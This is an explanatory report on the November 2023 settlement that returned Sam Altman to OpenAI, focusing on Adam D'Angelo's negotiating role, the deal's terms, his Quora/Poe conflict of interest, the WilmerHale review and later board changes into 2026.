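Best of AI's *OpenAI Director Who Helped Oust Altman Now Key Player in Startup's Future* (2023) summarises a Bloomberg profile, published a week after the deal, that calls D'Angelo a crucial figure in the negotiations. The other evidence mostly supports this. On Sunday he was looking for a "configuration" that both sides could accept, and on Monday the employee who wanted the board gone rang him. On Tuesday he talked with Altman, and he was the only director Bloomberg named as taking part in that day's discussions.

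Two people gave the Financial Times a different account, saying that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated together and secured both the investigation and Altman's absence from the board. A third person, close to the directors' thinking, called them a united team. People on the directors' side had reason to stress their unity, but Altman also thanked all three for working with him towards the solution.

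The two descriptions are compatible if D'Angelo did much of the talking and the three decided together. He was an established figure in Silicon Valley, while Toner and McCauley were relative outsiders, so Altman's side may have found him easier to approach. D'Angelo and Sutskever, who now wanted Altman back, were one vote short of electing a new board, so Toner or McCauley had to vote for a deal under which both lost their seats.

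## The terms of the agreement and why D'Angelo kept his seat

OpenAI announced the settlement in a short post on X that gave only two terms. According to Fortune, the company said it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as CEO, with Taylor (as chair), Summers and D'Angelo as "a new initial board". The post did not mention a review, a larger board or a role for Microsoft. The press learned of the review and the larger board from people familiar with the talks, and OpenAI confirmed both eight days later.

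### The terms

The day after the announcement, The Verge's *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI* (2023) described the deal as done except for some last-minute paperwork. The paperwork took until 29 November, when Altman officially got his job back, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. The agreement does not appear to be public. The closest thing to an official text is two messages to staff from Altman and Taylor, which OpenAI published on 29 November.

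Altman became chief executive again, Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, and Brockman rejoined the management. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman wrote that he had no ill will toward Sutskever and that they were discussing how he could continue working at OpenAI.

Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back. The independent directors had reportedly secured assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board, but The Verge reported within a day that he wanted a seat on the larger board that was to follow. Either the assurances covered only the initial board or the two sides understood them differently.

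The initial board was meant to be temporary. According to The Verge's sources, its main job was to vet and appoint a board of up to nine people, who would then reset OpenAI's governance. The three initial members therefore had influence beyond their own votes, because they would choose the directors who came after them.

Both sides also agreed to an independent review. Taylor told the staff that a committee of the board would oversee it.

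The last term gave Microsoft a non-voting observer, who could follow the board's discussions but not take part in its decisions. It is unclear whether this was part of the 21 November agreement or was added later. The Verge reported that Microsoft wanted a full seat, but Nadella has said publicly that it did not, according to GeekWire. On 29 November, hours before OpenAI announced the observer, Meyer (2023) relayed reports in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat. An observer met the one wish Nadella had expressed in public, that there be no more "surprises".

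The two sides had also bargained over what to say in public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that Altman at one point offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer suggests that he knew of at least one specific complaint and did not think it absurd, though it was not quite a confession, since he made it to get his job back. His message of 29 November thanks D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley but contains no apology.

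| Question | Independent directors wanted | Altman and his supporters wanted | Result in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman back only under new directors they trusted | Altman back at once | Altman back |
| Old board | Successors agreed before anyone left | Every director out | Three out, D'Angelo still in |
| Altman's board seat | No seat | A seat | No seat on the initial board |
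| New directors | People who could control Altman | People such as Penny Pritzker and Diane Greene | Taylor and Summers |
| Review | A law firm's review of Altman's leadership | No review, until Tuesday | A law firm's review of the whole affair |
| Microsoft | No reported demand | A board seat for Microsoft, according to The Verge | A non-voting observer |

Commentators disagreed about who had won. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* argued that although the old board had overreached and explained itself terribly, it had still put a new governance structure in place, with Altman and Brockman off the board. Gizmodo's *Altman Returns to OpenAI. The Board?* said the new directors "undoubtedly" represented Altman's interests. On the terms alone, Platformer's argument was stronger, because the directors had given Altman his job back but kept most of the safeguards they had asked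 for on Sunday. However, Altman returned immediately, while the new board still had to make the safeguards work.

### Why D'Angelo stayed

The only explanation from people familiar with the talks, reported by The Verge, is that D'Angelo stayed to give the previous board some representation. Gizmodo's explanation, that he stayed for continuity, is nearly the same. Nobody has reported who first asked for him to stay, and D'Angelo does not appear to have given his own account.

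D'Angelo's part in the talks and his standing in Silicon Valley probably both helped him keep his seat. But the Financial Times did not say that his standing saved it, and the summaries of Bloomberg's profile by Best of AI and in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo, who will remain on OpenAI's board* do not give his part in the talks as the reason he stayed.

It is easier to see why the others were poor candidates. Sutskever could hardly serve as the old board's one representative, since he had publicly regretted the decision to fire Altman. Toner had clashed with OpenAI's executives on the day of the firing, and Brockman later testified that he had supported removing her from the board. There is no comparable report about McCauley, but she was less well known to investors, whom Altman's backers wanted the new board to reassure.

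D'Angelo was also someone Altman could work with. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo reunite for Thanksgiving following OpenAI boardroom drama* calls him an old friend of Altman's. The two met on Thanksgiving, two days after the deal, and Altman posted that they had spent a "really nice few hours" together. The post is weak evidence of how they felt, because it was good publicity for a settlement that was not yet final. Altman's private messages to Microsoft are better evidence, because in them he proposed a board that included D'Angelo, even though he disliked the arrangement.

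D'Angelo's seat was useful to Toner and McCauley because he was the only member of the new board who had received Sutskever's memo and heard the complaints about Altman firsthand. He could tell Taylor and Summers what the old board had known.

D'Angelo may also have bargained to keep his own seat. He was negotiating over a board he sat on, and he was the only one of the four to stay on it, but no source reports that he bargained for this. Toner and McCauley, at least one of whom had to vote for the deal, may simply have thought him the best representative they could get.

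### Poe and the conflict of interest

The most serious objection to keeping D'Angelo was his job as chief executive of Quora, which was both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. Quora's Poe service gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, and someone who used OpenAI's models through Poe had less need of ChatGPT.

Quora released Poe to a limited group in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the general public in February 2023. Sources give either date for its launch.

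D'Angelo was closely involved with Poe. *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023), a newsletter published after the crisis, calls it his "pet project". The newsletter's author had met him about eight months before the firing, at a conference where he was promoting Poe on stage. In the corridor, the author asked him whether OpenAI's board was looking for replacements for Hoffman and Zilis. D'Angelo said yes and would not elaborate.

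A director in that position can see a competitor's confidential plans and vote on them. The timing of the firing added to the worry. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced that customers could build their own versions of ChatGPT, which resembled something Poe already offered. The board announced Altman's dismissal 11 days later.

The conflict is a weak explanation for the firing, though. Three other directors voted the same way, none of them ran a chatbot company, and Sutskever had long been considering Altman's removal. Poe also relied on OpenAI's models, so a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt it. Poe did not become much of a business either. Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams* reports that Quora's question-and-answer site subsidised it until D'Angelo ended the arrangement in 2026 and laid off staff. But he could not have known that in 2023, and may have had high hopes for Poe.

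The objection is stronger against his keeping the seat, because a conflict can disqualify a director who has never acted on it. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least his partial recusal, after Quora launched its chatbot. Under a partial recusal, D'Angelo would have kept his seat but stayed out of some board business, presumably anything involving competing products.

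Brockman had reason to resent D'Angelo, who had voted him off the board. But as OpenAI's president, he was testifying for a company whose board still included D'Angelo, and he had little to gain by embarrassing it. WIRED does not report when he took this position or whether he put it to the other directors. D'Angelo did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI on this point. OpenAI's website lists D'Angelo as an independent director.

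The old board had dealt with a director's outside ties before. Brockman testified that several directors wanted to remove Zilis after learning that Musk was the father of her twins, but that the board voted to keep her. No account describes a similar vote on D'Angelo.

### The independent review

In his message of 29 November, Altman named all three members of the initial board as overseers of the review. By 8 December, it was overseen by a committee of just Taylor and Summers, who chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving D'Angelo out, but he had voted for the decision under review and was an obvious witness to it.

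Taylor and Summers were not entirely detached either, since both had helped bring about the settlement. Altman had thanked them for having "put their lives on hold" to help. At the end of the review, they recommended that the board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman, which was part of the same deal that had made them directors.

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November had accurately set out its decision and its reasons. It found that the board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but in haste, without a full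 inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to answer. The board had also failed to foresee that the firing would destabilise the company.

The best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not mean that the firing was improper, because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. The finding also does not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. The summary describes none of the incidents behind their distrust.

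OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report. The public has only the committee's summary and what Taylor told reporters. He said the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the summary. Outsiders therefore cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Toner and McCauley had wanted an outside body to test their reasons for firing Altman, but the public never learned in any detail what WilmerHale concluded about them.

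D'Angelo had a part in the outcome as a member of the full board, which received the committee's recommendation. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If Taylor was speaking for the board, D'Angelo had endorsed Altman less than four months after voting to dismiss him.

### How long the terms lasted

With the review finished, OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024, three and a half months after the settlement, that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested to Altman during the talks; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, without saying which conflicts it meant, and set up a whistleblower hotline.

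These appointments fulfilled the promise of a larger board. In November D'Angelo had needed only Summers to form a majority, but now he was one of seven members, including Altman. Unlike Altman, Brockman has not returned to the board.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, GeekWire reports. His resignation left Taylor and D'Angelo as the only remaining members of the initial board.

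*Musk v. Altman* made much of the bargaining over the board public but produced no ruling on it. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from the board. On 18 May 2026 the jury, whose role WIRED describes as advisory, found that Musk had brought his claims after the legal deadline set by the statute of limitations. It therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had too much say in choosing the directors, or whether D'Angelo should have been one of them.

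D'Angelo has outlasted nearly everyone else involved. In June 2026 Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) called him the board's longest-serving director, and Palazzolo listed him in a chart of OpenAI's leadership updated on 16 July. The board has kept growing. In July the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation mentioned no departures when it announced his appointment, which brought the board to eleven directors if nobody had left.

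D'Angelo still held his seat in late 2026. That November he became executive chair of Quora, and John Peacock took over as chief executive. The change takes D'Angelo out of the daily management of a company that competes with OpenAI, but he still has an interest in how well Poe does.
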